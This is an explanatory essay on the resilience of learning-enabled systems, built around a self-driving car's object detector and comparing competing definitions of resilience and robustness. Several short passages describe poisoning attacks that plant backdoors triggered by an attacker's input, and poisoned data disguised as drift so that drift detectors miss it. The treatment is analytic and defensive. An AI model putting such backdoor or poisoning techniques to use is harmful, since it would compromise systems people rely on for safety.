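# Resilience of learning-enabled systems: absorbing disturbance, recovering and adapting across the lifecycle

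## Learning-enabled systems, their disturbances and the three capacities

A learning-enabled system is an engineered system with at least one component whose behaviour comes from training on data. The rest of the system can be conventional. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) uses the term for any system that embeds software built with machine learning, and *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) names self-driving road vehicles as the most notable case.

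Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, quote a widely cited definition under which a resilient system can absorb disturbances, recover from failures and adapt to changing conditions without an unacceptable loss of performance. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to robustness, which means maintaining performance under a stated set of disturbances. A more ambitious proposal would require the three capacities throughout a system's life, from design to retirement. Judging that proposal requires a clear idea of what can go wrong with a trained component and what counts as coping with it.

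### The detector and the car around it

In a self-driving car that uses a camera, for example, a neural network called the detector receives each image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label (car, bus, truck, person) and a confidence score. The detector's behaviour depends on millions of stored numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the boxes match the ones people drew on example images.

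The detector is a small part of the car. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of resilience in machines that combine computing with physical parts, divides a self-driving vehicle into perception, planning and control. Perception, which includes the detector, builds a picture of the surroundings from the sensors. Planning chooses a path, on timescales from the whole trip down to a fraction of a second, and control turns the path into steering and braking within milliseconds. The wider system also includes other sensors such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), monitors that check for odd inputs or outputs, a fallback mode, human operators, and a retraining pipeline (the people and software that collect and label new images, then train, test and release a new version).

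A car can stay safe even when its detector fails. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, describes one way to achieve this. A monitor checks whether the inputs still resemble the training data, and a decision block switches from the neural network to a simpler controller that performs less well but has stronger assurance. The paper adds that such monitors were still a research topic and that nobody could guarantee their reliability. An excellent detector, meanwhile, is little use if its bounding boxes reach the planner too late. Bagchi and colleagues accordingly treat resilience as a property of the whole system, including its users. A claim of resilience therefore needs to specify whether it concerns the network or the car.

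### Drift, faults and attacks

*Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) sorts the disturbances that threaten learning-enabled systems into drift, faults and attacks.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in the right answers to them, relative to its training data. For an image x with right answer y, the distribution of inputs P(x) can change while P(y | x) stays the same. Snow, for example, changes how a bus looks, but "bus" is still the right answer. The class frequencies P(y) can also change, as when a city opens new bus lanes and buses appear far more often than they did in the detector's training images. Finally, the right answer itself, P(y | x), can change. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker,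 2025) gives the example of a "vehicle" label that is later split into cars, buses and auto-rickshaws, so an answer that used to be correct no longer is. Moskalenko and colleagues classify the splitting of classes as a change in frequency, but it fits at least as well as a change in the right answer. In practice, several of these changes often occur together.

A fault is a defect in hardware, software or data that can make the system err. A dead camera is an obvious fault, but a flipped bit in a stored weight is harder to notice, and its effect depends almost entirely on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. If the weight is 0.05, flipping the last fraction bit changes it by about four billionths, while flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 2^128, to roughly 1.7 × 10^37.

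*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) traced this effect in object detectors. Trained weights cluster around zero, where the top exponent bit is 0, so flipping a bit in a weight rarely produces a huge value unless it is that bit. The damaging flips, in weights or intermediate results, filled images with false objects or, in some models, removed up to 90% of the correct detections. When *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) injected random single-bit flips into three detectors and two image classifiers, only about 1–3% corrupted the output, which is close to the rate expected if one of the 32 bit positions caused nearly all the harm.

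Attacks are deliberate disturbances. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a trained model, such as a road sign, in a way that people would hardly notice but that causes a wrong output. In a poisoning attack, someone plants false examples in the training data, so that training builds the wrong behaviour into the model's weights. Sen and Dasgupta note that poisoning can also install a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger.

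The families overlap. Moskalenko and colleagues describe attackers who deliberately cause faults by flipping chosen memory bits, either with a laser or by reading neighbouring memory cells very fast. They also describe poisoning that imitates drift, and report that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish it from real drift. This second overlap is more troublesome because learning from the new data is the right response to real drift, but it is what the attacker wants when the drift is fake.

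These disturbances enter in different places at different stages of the system's life: requirements, data collection, training, testing, deployment, operation, updating and retirement. Official lists differ mainly in how they group these stages. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* page has "discover", "operate" and "retire", with finer steps inside the first two. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, from ISO/IEC, adds continuous validation after deployment.

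| Disturbance | Example for the detector | Stage of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in inputs | First snow, after training on clear weather only | Operation, through a gap left at data collection |
| Drift in class frequencies | New bus lanes bring many more buses | Operation |
| Drift in the right answer | "Vehicle" splits into finer classes | Requirements, when someone revises them during service |
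| Hardware fault | Flipped weight bit, dead camera | Mostly operation |
| Data or software fault | Wrong labels, a bug in the training code | Data collection, training, updating |
| Attack on inputs | Doctored road sign | Operation |
| Attack on training data | Planted images with false labels | Data collection, and again at each update |
| Attack on the stored model | Malicious code sent through the update channel | Deployment, updating |

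Testing adds few disturbances, but it determines which earlier ones go undetected. If the test set, like the training set, contains only images with clear skies, a detector that fails in snow will pass.

### Absorption, recovery and adaptation

Absorption means limiting how far performance falls while a disturbance acts. Recovery means bringing performance back to an acceptable level. That level can be lower than the original, and Bagchi and colleagues argue for "just good enough" recovery, which restores the functions that safety depends on and leaves the rest for later. Adaptation is a lasting change that helps the system cope better with later disturbances or new conditions. Evaluators can test for adaptation by checking whether, when the same or a similar disturbance returns, the system loses less function, recovers faster, or both (Vogel and Langendörfer, 2025, *Enhancing Cyber-Resilience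 in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems*).

Snow can degrade the performance of a detector trained only on clear days. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them, without further training, on 496 images of snowy streets. They used mAP50, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The overall score fell by between 16% and 24% in snow, depending on the detector. Scores for cars hardly fell, but those for trucks fell by 24–40% and those for buses by 45–66%. YOLO11m, one of the stronger detectors, found about 57% of the buses in clear weather and 34% in snow.

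The bus figures call for some caution because the snow images contain only 68 buses and the clear-weather baseline comes from a different dataset. Part of the fall may therefore reflect different streets and buses. All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, probably more because the fog images contain only 23 buses than because of the fog itself. Still, it is realistic for scores to fall sharply on some classes and barely on others, and the average hides this difference.

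Absorption is what keeps those missed buses from becoming collisions. Some of it could come from the detector if it were trained on more varied weather, but the rest has to come from the car. Sen and Dasgupta describe vehicles that rely more on the remaining sensors when one fails, and that slow down or stop when an anomaly detector fires. Slowing down is a form of graceful degradation, a planned switch to a reduced but acceptable service. Other sensors can also help a good deal. *SnowyLane* (2025) tested ways to locate the lane by finding the posts along rural roads. In simulated snowfall, two ordinary camera detectors found no posts, while the lidar-based versions still performed well.

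The system recovers when the fleet operator gathers snow images, has people label them, trains a new version and installs it, and the score on buses returns to an acceptable level. If the snow melts instead, the score also returns, but the system contributed nothing, and the car will do no better in the next snowfall. A return to normal performance is therefore weak evidence of a capacity to recover unless its cause is known.

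The new version also adapts the system if it performs better in the next snow. A temporary remedy can provide recovery without adaptation. For example, a remote driver who takes over for the afternoon restores the service but leaves the detector unchanged. In a companion paper, *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (2025), Vogel and Langendörfer make a similar distinction between two layers of a system. One layer switches countermeasures on and off in near-real time, while the other learns from the results and changes policies and architecture over the long term.

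Whether the car "adapted" also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Vogel and Langendörfer define adaptation as self-modification, and a detector with fixed weights does not modify itself. If the engineers who retrain it are not part of the system, they repaired the car, and it has no capacity to adapt. The system does have that capacity if it includes the operators and the retraining pipeline. This wider boundary seems more useful for a product that a company maintains for years, but it makes the capacity to adapt depend on budgets and staff as well as software.

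### Two senses of "cycle"

The literature uses "cycle" in two senses. The first is the disturbance cycle, the phases around a single event: prepare, absorb, recover and adapt. Moskalenko and colleagues take these phases from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on natural disasters, and call a more detailed version the "operating cycle" of an AI system. Vogel and Langendörfer call a similar loop (anticipation, error analysis, recovery, adaptation) the "Cyber-Resilience Life-Cycle". The second sense, used in the standards, is the system lifecycle, which runs from requirements to retirement. "Resilient across the life cycle" can therefore mean that a system handles one disturbance, such as a snowfall, from start to finish, or that it stays resilient over a service life of, say, fifteen years.

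Disturbance cycles repeat within the system's lifecycle, and adapting after the first snow prepares the system for the second. Because adaptation often means a new model version, a single event can send the system back through data collection, training, testing and deployment. ISO/IEC's *AI system life cycle processes* allows for this by including monitoring for decay and for the need to retrain. According to the Australian page, problems after deployment could change even the requirements.

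Each return to earlier lifecycle stages creates another opportunity for labelling errors and poisoned data to enter. It can also undo previous safety work. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* warns that changing a learned component can invalidate an assurance case, the structured argument and evidence that persuaded people to rely on the system.

Even the order of the phases is open to argument. Vogel and Langendörfer originally put recovery before adaptation but have since reversed them. They argue that a system that restores itself before changing its countermeasures may come to treat the effects of the disturbance as normal and carry the error through many later cycles. This is convincing for a poisoned detector, because retraining on the same contaminated data would restore the backdoor along with the score, so the data checks have to change first. It is less convincing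 for snow, because a car in traffic needs to regain a safe state within seconds, and its detector can be improved later.

### What learning changes

Conventional machines also face weather, broken parts and sabotage, but one difference is that a trained component can fail without stopping. In the snow tests by Mahin and colleagues, the detectors kept returning boxes, and nothing in that output marks a bus they missed. Confidence scores may not reveal the problem either. For YOLO11m, the average gap between confidence and actual correctness narrowed slightly, from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.016 in snow. The measure covers only the boxes that the detector returns, so a missed bus does not affect it.

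A trained model can become obsolete when its environment changes, even if no part of it has broken. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in cyber-physical systems, points out that real installations keep changing through wear, shifts in the environment and gradual changes of configuration, and that machine-learning components are highly sensitive to such shifts. If a detector's city changes, its weights stay the same but may no longer fit the conditions there. Inspecting the weights alone won't reveal this mismatch, because finding it takes fresh data with correct labels.

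Further training can repair a model but also damage it. Muralidhara and colleagues measured both effects on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, scoring it by how well its regions overlap the true ones. After training on clear daytime images, it scored 61.5 on such scenes. After further training on night, snow, rain and fog, it scored 61.8 on those conditions, but its clear-weather score dropped to 41.6. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the weights held before. In the same study, an object detector was trained on simulated day scenes and then on night scenes, and its score on day scenes fell from 36.2 to 28.8. A fleet retrained this way for winter could therefore have a worse detector in spring than it had in autumn.

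Training on the old and new images together avoided the loss, with scores of 62.0 in clear weather and 61.4 in bad weather. This works only if the operator still has the old images and the resources to retrain on everything, so the choice of what data to keep, made long before it snows, limits how well the system can recover.

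## How resilience has been defined, and how it differs from robustness

The idea that a system should absorb, recover and adapt came to machine learning from ecology, by way of earthquake engineering, disaster planning and computer security. Each field measured something different and called it "resilience", so two engineers can agree on every fact about a detector's performance in snow and still disagree about whether it is resilient.

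### From forests to neural networks

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, separated two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist while keeping the same relationships between populations.

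A plot of the number of predators against the number of prey shows how stability and resilience can differ. The ecosystem's state at any moment is a point on the plot, which traces a path as the populations change. Around an equilibrium there may be a region in which every path leads back to the equilibrium, which Holling called a domain of attraction. Outside it, paths lead elsewhere, for instance to the extinction of one species. Stability describes how the point moves inside the region, while resilience describes how hard it is to push the point out or to shrink the region until the point is no longer in it.

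The spruce budworm, an insect that attacks balsam fir in eastern Canada, had broken out six times since the early 1700s. An outbreak needs mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. It kills much of the fir but spares most of the spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grows back. The populations swing enormously, but the forest keeps its mix of species, which Holling attributes to the swings. In the Great Lakes, by contrast, lake sturgeon, herring and whitefish gave high catches for long periods under intense fishing and then collapsed. When the fishing eased, their numbers showed no sign of returning to earlier levels.

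In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) called both properties resilience. "Engineering resilience" is resistance to disturbance together with speed of return to equilibrium, which is roughly what he had called stability in 1973. "Ecological resilience" is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before its structure changes and it starts to behave differently. Which of them matters depends on how many stable states the system has. If there is only one, the system always returns to it, and what matters is how far it moved and how long it took to return. If there are several, a system can recover quickly from every small disturbance and still be close to the point where a slightly larger one would push it into a different state.

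One of Holling's examples is the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, where wild herds grazed in intense bursts. This preserved deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses beside more productive ones. Ranchers switched to steady, moderate grazing, and the productive grasses took over. The land yielded more, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn it into shrubland. A retraining pipeline can settle into a bad state too. A poisoned detector that relearns its backdoor at every update would score well on a measure of return speed, because it returns promptly to its previous state.

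Earthquake engineers kept the idea of a single equilibrium, since people want their city's water supply and hospitals back as they were. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues included robustness and rapidity among the components of a community's resilience to earthquakes. Robustness is how well a building or network keeps its function under a given amount of stress, and rapidity is how soon the lost function returns.

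The US National Academies' 2012 definition came out of disaster planning. Linkov and Kott (2018), in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience*, list its four phases: preparing for harmful events, absorbing them, recovering from them and adapting to them "more successfully". They match each phase with a feature that several disciplines share. Preparing means identifying the critical functions, absorbing depends on thresholds beyond which the system shifts to another regime, recovering takes time, and adapting relies on memory of earlier events. The list therefore combines Holling's threshold with the recovery time used in engineering, and adds a requirement to improve, which neither of his two measures includes.

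Researchers soon applied these phases to learning systems. In *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018) used neural networks to attack and defend a simulated power grid. They illustrated resilience with a hypothetical system that suffers two damaging events. The first pushes its performance below the point of failure. The system then recovers and improves, and its performance stays above that point during the second.

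In 2023, Moskalenko and colleagues extended the phases to AI in general and split them more finely, into forecasting, prevention of degradation, detection, response, recovery, adaptation and evolution. Detection deserves its own phase because a trained component can keep running after it fails. They found that the researchers whose work they reviewed rarely considered more than one of these properties at a time. Some measured how much disturbance a model absorbed but ignored how fast it recovered, while a study of learning algorithms under drift compared only the speed of recovery.

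Recent work on networks and devices has widened the definition again. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) defines resilience as the capability to maintain and restore service in dynamic and uncertain environments throughout the system's lifecycle. This is close to the proposal to require the three capacities from design to retirement. For edge AI, in which models run on devices near the sensors, Sen and Dasgupta distinguish security mechanisms, which try to prevent a compromise, from resilience mechanisms, which keep the system working when prevention is incomplete.

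### Where robustness stops

Moskalenko and colleagues treat robustness as the absorption part of resilience. A robust model limits the fall in performance, and a resilient one can also detect the disturbance, degrade gracefully, recover and improve. Robustness is therefore necessary but not sufficient for full resilience. This view agrees with that of the earthquake engineers, and it has a practical advantage because existing measurements of robustness remain useful as part of a larger assessment.

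Linkov and Kott separate the two ideas more sharply. If two systems perform equally well and suffer the same unexpected impact, the more robust one has the higher performance afterward. If an impact has damaged two systems equally, the more resilient one has recovered to a higher level after some period T. An assessment of resilience therefore assumes that damage has already occurred.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their chapter, which defines cyber resilience as the ability to prepare, absorb, recover and adapt. If resilience includes absorption, its assessment must begin before absorption ends. Linkov and Kott do accept that resilience and robustness interact, because recovery usually takes longer when the damage is greater, and a system that lacks robustness will often fail beyond recovery.

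A different approach looks at the disturbance. Bennis (2025), in *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, restricts robustness to stressors that the designers know about, and describes it as a min-max problem. In symbols, the designer chooses the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over δ in Δ of L(θ, δ),

where L is the loss, δ is a disturbance and Δ is the set of disturbances the designer has specified. The solution offers protection against the worst case in Δ and promises nothing outside it. Resilience, for Bennis, concerns what happens outside, where the system has to withstand, recover and adapt while it is running.

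*Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network built to survive the failure of up to N nodes. If more than N fail, a purely robust design may collapse. The designers could raise N, but protecting against every possible number of failures would take an impractical amount of spare equipment. At some point, the money is better spent on detecting new problems and reconfiguring the network.

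That argument about cost is persuasive, but the distinction between known and unforeseen disturbances is less so. Linkov and Kott reverse it, stressing the word "unexpected" in their definition of robustness because, they argue, any well-designed system should cope with ordinary, anticipated conditions. An entry on the *System Resilience* page of SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, recommends resilience to both emergent risks and known issues. Whether a disturbance was foreseen is also a fact about the designers rather than the system. If one team expected snow and another did not, but both produced detectors with the same weights, the detectors would fail to detect the same buses, and it would be odd to call one robust and the other resilient. Bennis's contrast between offline design and online adaptation avoids this problem because it refers to what the system does.

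Wang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between robust and adaptable systems. A robust system withstands uncertainty without changing its decisions, behaviour or configuration, while an adaptable one adjusts them. When a base station fails, a robust wireless network keeps its users connected because each user already has links to several stations, while an adaptable network finds new routes and reallocates capacity. They include both properties in resilience, along with two kinds of restoration. A system is survivable if it can return to its intended performance from a degraded but tolerable level, and recoverable if it can return from below the minimum required.

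This distinction is easier to apply than one based on foresight because an observer can usually check whether a configuration changed. The classification still depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. For example, a car that slows down when its detector becomes unreliable is adaptable, even though the network inside it has not changed. Adaptability in this sense also includes temporary measures such as rerouting, so it is broader than adaptation defined as a lasting change.

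### Two invented fleets

Two hypothetical fleets of self-driving cars, Sturdy and Nimble, each have a detector that finds 80 of every 100 buses in clear weather. The operators aim to keep that number at 70 or more and require at least 50.

Sturdy's designers expected snow and trained for it, then froze the detector and closed the retraining pipeline. Nimble's designers trained only on clear days but kept a fast retraining crew. When it snows, Sturdy's detector finds 72 of every 100 buses. Nimble's drops to 30, but a new version brings it back to 80 two days later. Later, a supplier changes the lens in both fleets' cameras, which neither team had foreseen, and both detectors drop to 30. Sturdy's stays at 30, while Nimble's is back at 80 within two days. But training on the new images overwrites what Nimble's detector learned about snow, so it is at 30 again when the next winter begins.

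| Distinction | Sturdy | Nimble |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness is the absorption part of resilience (Moskalenko and colleagues) | Absorbs snow, but cannot recover or adapt: partly resilient | Recovers, but absorbs little and keeps no lasting gain: partly resilient |
| Robustness sets the depth, resilience the speed of return (Linkov and Kott) | More robust in snow, less resilient after the lens change | Less robust in snow, more resilient after the lens change |
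| Robustness covers specified disturbances, resilience unforeseen ones (Bennis) | Robust to snow, not resilient to the new lens | Not robust to snow, but resilient to snow and the new lens |
| Robust systems keep their configuration, adaptable ones change it (Wang and colleagues) | Robust and therefore resilient to snow, not resilient to the new lens | Recoverable and therefore resilient to both |

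The definitions differ most on how to classify Sturdy's performance in the snow. Wang and colleagues count a system as resilient if its performance either stays above the intended level or returns to it, so Sturdy qualifies, with 72 against an intended level of 70. Under Bennis's definition, the same result shows only robustness, because the specification included the snow. Linkov and Kott's test for resilience does not apply, because it compares systems that have suffered equal damage, and Sturdy lost 8 buses in the snow while Nimble lost 50. Their test for robustness also fits poorly, because the snow surprised only one of the two teams. The lens change surprised both teams, and the two fleets' performance fell equally far, so by that test they were equally robust.

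The verdicts on Nimble are more worrying, because it counts as resilient under three of the four approaches even though it misses 70 of every 100 buses for two days each winter and never learns to do better. Nimble resembles the budworm forest, which persists through enormous swings, while Sturdy resembles the Great Lakes fisheries, which were steady until a disturbance from which they could not recover. Persistence was a reasonable criterion for a forest, but bus passengers also care how far performance falls.

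Treating robustness as one part of resilience seems most useful for learning-enabled systems, because a strength in one capacity then cannot hide a weakness in another. Evaluators would have to report that Sturdy cannot recover, and that Nimble fell to 30 and failed to adapt. Whether the disturbance was foreseen is still worth recording, but as a condition of the test.

### Other uses of the word

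Many papers use "resilience" for something narrower than any of these definitions. Moskalenko and colleagues cite one study in which it means robustness to adversarial attacks and another in which it means robustness to injected faults, such as flipped bits. They also quote a general definition under which a system need only withstand stressors, not recover from them. The meaning can also vary within a single work. Sen and Dasgupta define resilience as continuity after prevention fails, but they also write that adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples to the training data, improves resilience. Adversarial training is a preventive measure that improves resistance.

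Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, define resilience exactly, without reference to recovery. They study classifiers built from decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests on its features. Let A(x) be the set of all altered versions of an input x that an attacker could produce. A classifier is stable on x if its prediction stays the same for every input in A(x), and robust on x if it is stable on x and its prediction for x is correct.

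Testers measure robustness on a particular test set, but slightly different test points could have given another result. In the paper's illustration, a small shift in the points reduces the same classifier's robustness from 0.7 to 0.4. To account for this, the paper defines a neighbourhood N(x) of inputs close to x that testers might have drawn instead. The classifier is "resilient" on x if it is robust on x and stable on every point in N(x). It need not be correct on the neighbours, because nobody knows their true labels.

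Resilience in this sense can never exceed robustness, which in turn can never exceed accuracy. In the illustration it is 0.4 for both test sets, so a lucky choice of test points no longer raises the score. This corrects a real weakness in robustness testing. The measure is also a stricter form of absorption, and a frozen classifier can get a perfect score. A classifier that gives every input the same label is stable everywhere, so its resilience equals its accuracy. Anyone who compares "resilience" scores across papers therefore needs to check whether the experiments gave the model a chance to recover.

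### Stretching when surprised

David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, thinks that robustness and recovery together still leave out the most important capacity. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) sorts uses of the word "resilience" into four concepts. The first is rebound from trauma to equilibrium, and the second is robustness. The third is "graceful extensibility", the capacity to stretch when a surprise challenges the system's boundaries. The fourth is network architectures that can sustain the ability to adapt as conditions evolve.

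Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* explains the third idea. Resources are finite, so every system has a limit to what it can handle. A brittle system collapses suddenly when events push it past that limit. An extensible one brings in new resources, changes its priorities and carries on in a different way, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty disaster. The danger sign is saturation, when current demands have used up the capacity to respond. Two hospitals may treat today's patients equally well, but if one has half its beds free and the other has none, only the first can take in the victims of a crash tonight. Woods therefore proposes measuring how much capacity remains and comparing it with what current and coming events will require.

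This capacity has to exist before a surprise occurs, and Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that efforts to make a system faster and cheaper tend to use it up. He quotes the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle on systems that are "robust to perturbations they were designed to handle, yet fragile to unexpected perturbations". He thinks such systems fail less often than one might expect because people quietly depart from the plan and fix things. When managers respond to a surprise by demanding stricter compliance, they weaken the initiative that had kept the system working. Woods calls this improvisation a fundamentally human capability, however much technology assists it.

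One can argue that the three capacities leave room for extensibility. The working definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* covers adjustments before, during and after a disturbance, and the National Academies' list begins with preparation. In *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, Eisenberg presents robustness, extensibility, rebound and adaptability as outcomes that are all desirable in military systems, so there is no need to choose among them.

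The reply only partly succeeds, because adaptation is a lasting change made after an event, which is different from finding extra capacity during one. Nimble recovers in two days because its crew has one problem at a time. If the lens change had happened during the first snowfall, recovery might have taken weeks, and measurements from the two separate events would not have shown this. An assessment of a fleet should therefore include the workload of the people who maintain it.

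Researchers also disagree about where this capacity can reside. A detector with fixed weights cannot invent a new way of working, so today the operators and engineers would have to provide it. Bennis and colleagues hope to build it into machines. They distinguish inertia (staying put under stress), elasticity (returning to the original state) and plasticity (reorganising to keep working in conditions the system has not met before). They propose networked agents that would detect when their internal models no longer fit, then revise those models or change the structure of the network. Whether software can do this for surprises its designers never imagined is an empirical question that Woods's studies of hospitals and mission control cannot answer.

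### Gaining from stress

In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues that resilience is too modest an aim, because a resilient thing resists a shock and stays the same, whereas an antifragile thing gets better. Mathematically, let f(x) be a system's performance after a disturbance of size x. If f is convex (its graph curves upwards), the average of f(x) is at least f at the average x, so varied disturbances are at least as good for the system as constant ones with the same average size.

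Suppose a fleet retrains after every storm, and by the end of winter detects 80 of every 100 buses if there were no storms, 81 if there was one and 84 if there were two. The fleet benefits from irregular weather, because it averages 82 when winters alternate between no storms and two, compared with 81 when every winter has one.

The broader definitions of resilience already include a mild version of Taleb's requirement. Moskalenko and colleagues list the ability to improve under disturbance as a feature of resilient systems, and the hypothetical grid of Fischer and colleagues handles its second disturbance better than its first. Adaptation and antifragility have different baselines, however. A fleet that adapts copes better with the next snowfall than it did with the last, but to be antifragile it would have to end up better off than if it had never snowed.

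Antifragility, the capacity to gain from disturbance, is a poor requirement for a machine that can kill people. A crash may provide data that improves every later version of the detector, but this does not help the victims. Taleb accepts that a whole can benefit from the failure of its parts, as the restaurant trade improves when bad restaurants close. That is tolerable for restaurants, but not when the failures are car crashes. Developers can get some of the benefit more safely by applying the stress in simulation. A large enough shock will ruin any fleet, so a claim of antifragility, like a claim of robustness, must state the range of disturbances it covers.

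### Can a system fail to be resilient?

Fischer and colleagues complained in 2018 that resilience had no coherent and precise definition across fields, and seven years later Bennis still described it as a concept where "anything goes". The broad definition is also open to the more specific objection that no observation could show a system isn't resilient. If performance holds, the system absorbed the disturbance. If it falls and returns, the system recovered, and if the system comes back changed, it adapted. If performance never returns, the makers can still say that the disturbance was outside the system's scope. Extending the definition over the whole lifecycle makes this worse, because they can also say that the system will recover later.

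Claims that a system is resilient have to be falsifiable, even though the definition they rely on does not. They become testable once they name a disturbance, a performance measure, a lowest acceptable level and a deadline. An operator could claim, for example, that its fleet will always find at least 50 buses in 100 during the first snowfall of winter, will find at least 70 within two days, and will stay above 60 in the next comparable snowfall. Nimble fails this test as soon as it drops to 30 buses in 100.

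Sturdy passes every part of it without being able to recover or adapt, because the snow never lowered its performance enough to require either. A test provides evidence of recovery only if the disturbance exceeds what the system can absorb, as the new lens would have for Sturdy.

Unforeseen disturbances are harder to handle because nobody can write them into a claim. Testers can partly address this by keeping their chosen disturbances secret from the designers, but they can only choose disturbances they can imagine. Following Woods, they can also check for spare capacity before anything goes wrong, for instance by counting how many retraining jobs the crew could take on at once. Neither method can prove that a fleet will cope with the next unforeseen disturbance, but there is good reason to doubt that it will if it fails a secret test or its crew is already fully occupied.

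## What absorbs, recovers and adapts in a machine-learning model

A fleet's result in any such test depends on mechanisms inside the trained network and in the software, hardware and people around it. In a 2023 review, Moskalenko and colleagues matched dozens of published methods to the capacities they support. It matters where a mechanism acts, because engineers who change a network's weights may have to redo the safety argument they built on the old ones, whereas changing the surrounding system leaves the network as they tested it.

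### Absorbing a disturbance

The most common defence against attacks on a model's inputs is adversarial training. Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, write the objective as

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(F_θ(x + δ), y),

where the sum runs over n training images x with right answers y. F_θ is the network with weights θ, δ is a change to the pixels of one image, ε limits the size of that change, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the answer gets worse. This is the min-max problem that Bennis identifies with robustness, with small changes to images as the specified disturbances. The inner step finds the most harmful change to each image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

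Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, used images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. In each of 40 steps, they changed every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raised the loss, keeping the total change to any pixel within 0.3. The trained network read 98% of clean digits correctly and 91% of digits attacked this way. The method takes a lot of computation because each image needs 40 extra calculations.

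Snow can change pixels by more than a small per-pixel limit allows. One alternative is domain randomisation, in which developers generate synthetic images with so much variety that real conditions look like one more variation. Moskalenko and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind can absorb changes in the inputs. When the right answer for a given input changes, they expect these methods to help only if the changes are limited and the model is moderately sized, with few input features, unlike camera images, which have millions.

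A network tolerates faults that zero a weight better when its output doesn't depend heavily on any single weight. If an output is the sum of 100 equal contributions, zeroing one weight reduces it by 1%, but if one weight supplies half the sum, zeroing that weight halves the output. Developers can spread the contributions more evenly by adding a penalty for large weights to the training loss, or by adding noise during training so that the network cannot rely on any single path. Neither method helps when a flipped exponent bit turns 0.05 into 10^37, because that one value dominates the sum however evenly the other weights contribute. Capping the values that each layer can pass on is more useful against this kind of fault.

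A network can have many weights without sharing the work evenly among them. Dangarikar and Merkel pruned their networks by removing the smallest weights, retrained what was left, and then set growing shares of the remaining weights to zero. The pruned networks did not fail sooner, as they should have if spare weights were the source of fault tolerance. With 40% of the remaining weights at zero, the unpruned network averaged 70% accuracy, while one that had already lost 40% of its weights to pruning averaged 94%. The unpruned figure had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across the five runs, so this is no evidence that pruning helps, but it does count against the idea that a bigger network is automatically more fault-tolerant.

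Engineers can also run several networks and take a majority vote. If three detectors each miss 20% of buses, independently of one another, the majority misses a bus only when at least two of them do, which happens for 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of buses. In snow, however, voting can make detection worse. If each detector misses 66% of buses, as YOLO11m did in the tests by Mahin and colleagues, and the misses are still independent, the majority misses 73%. Reacting whenever any one detector reports a bus would cut the misses to 29%, but the car would also react to every false alarm.

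Real detectors do not fail independently, and three networks trained on the same clear-sky images will tend to miss the same buses. Delseny and colleagues list ways to make the copies differ. Separate training sets protect against corrupted data, different types of model protect against the weaknesses of one type, and separate hardware protects against hardware failure. Estimating how many shared failures these differences prevent was still an unsolved problem when they wrote in 2021.

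### Degrading gracefully

When a disturbance is too large to absorb, a system can still give a more limited answer or, at the extreme, no answer. Developers set a confidence threshold, and the system withholds any output that falls below it and passes the decision to a person or a more powerful model.

A coarser answer is often more useful than none. Suppose that a network gives an object a probability of 0.45 of being a bus, 0.40 of being a truck and 0.15 of being a car, and that the system requires at least 0.8 to accept a class. No single class qualifies, but "large vehicle" does, with a combined probability of 0.85, and that is enough for the self-driving car to keep its distance. Some networks are built with this hierarchy, predicting broad classes in their early layers and fine ones in their later layers. Moskalenko and colleagues point out that somebody also has to design the response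 to a coarse answer. For example, a planner that accepts only "bus" or "truck" cannot use "large vehicle".

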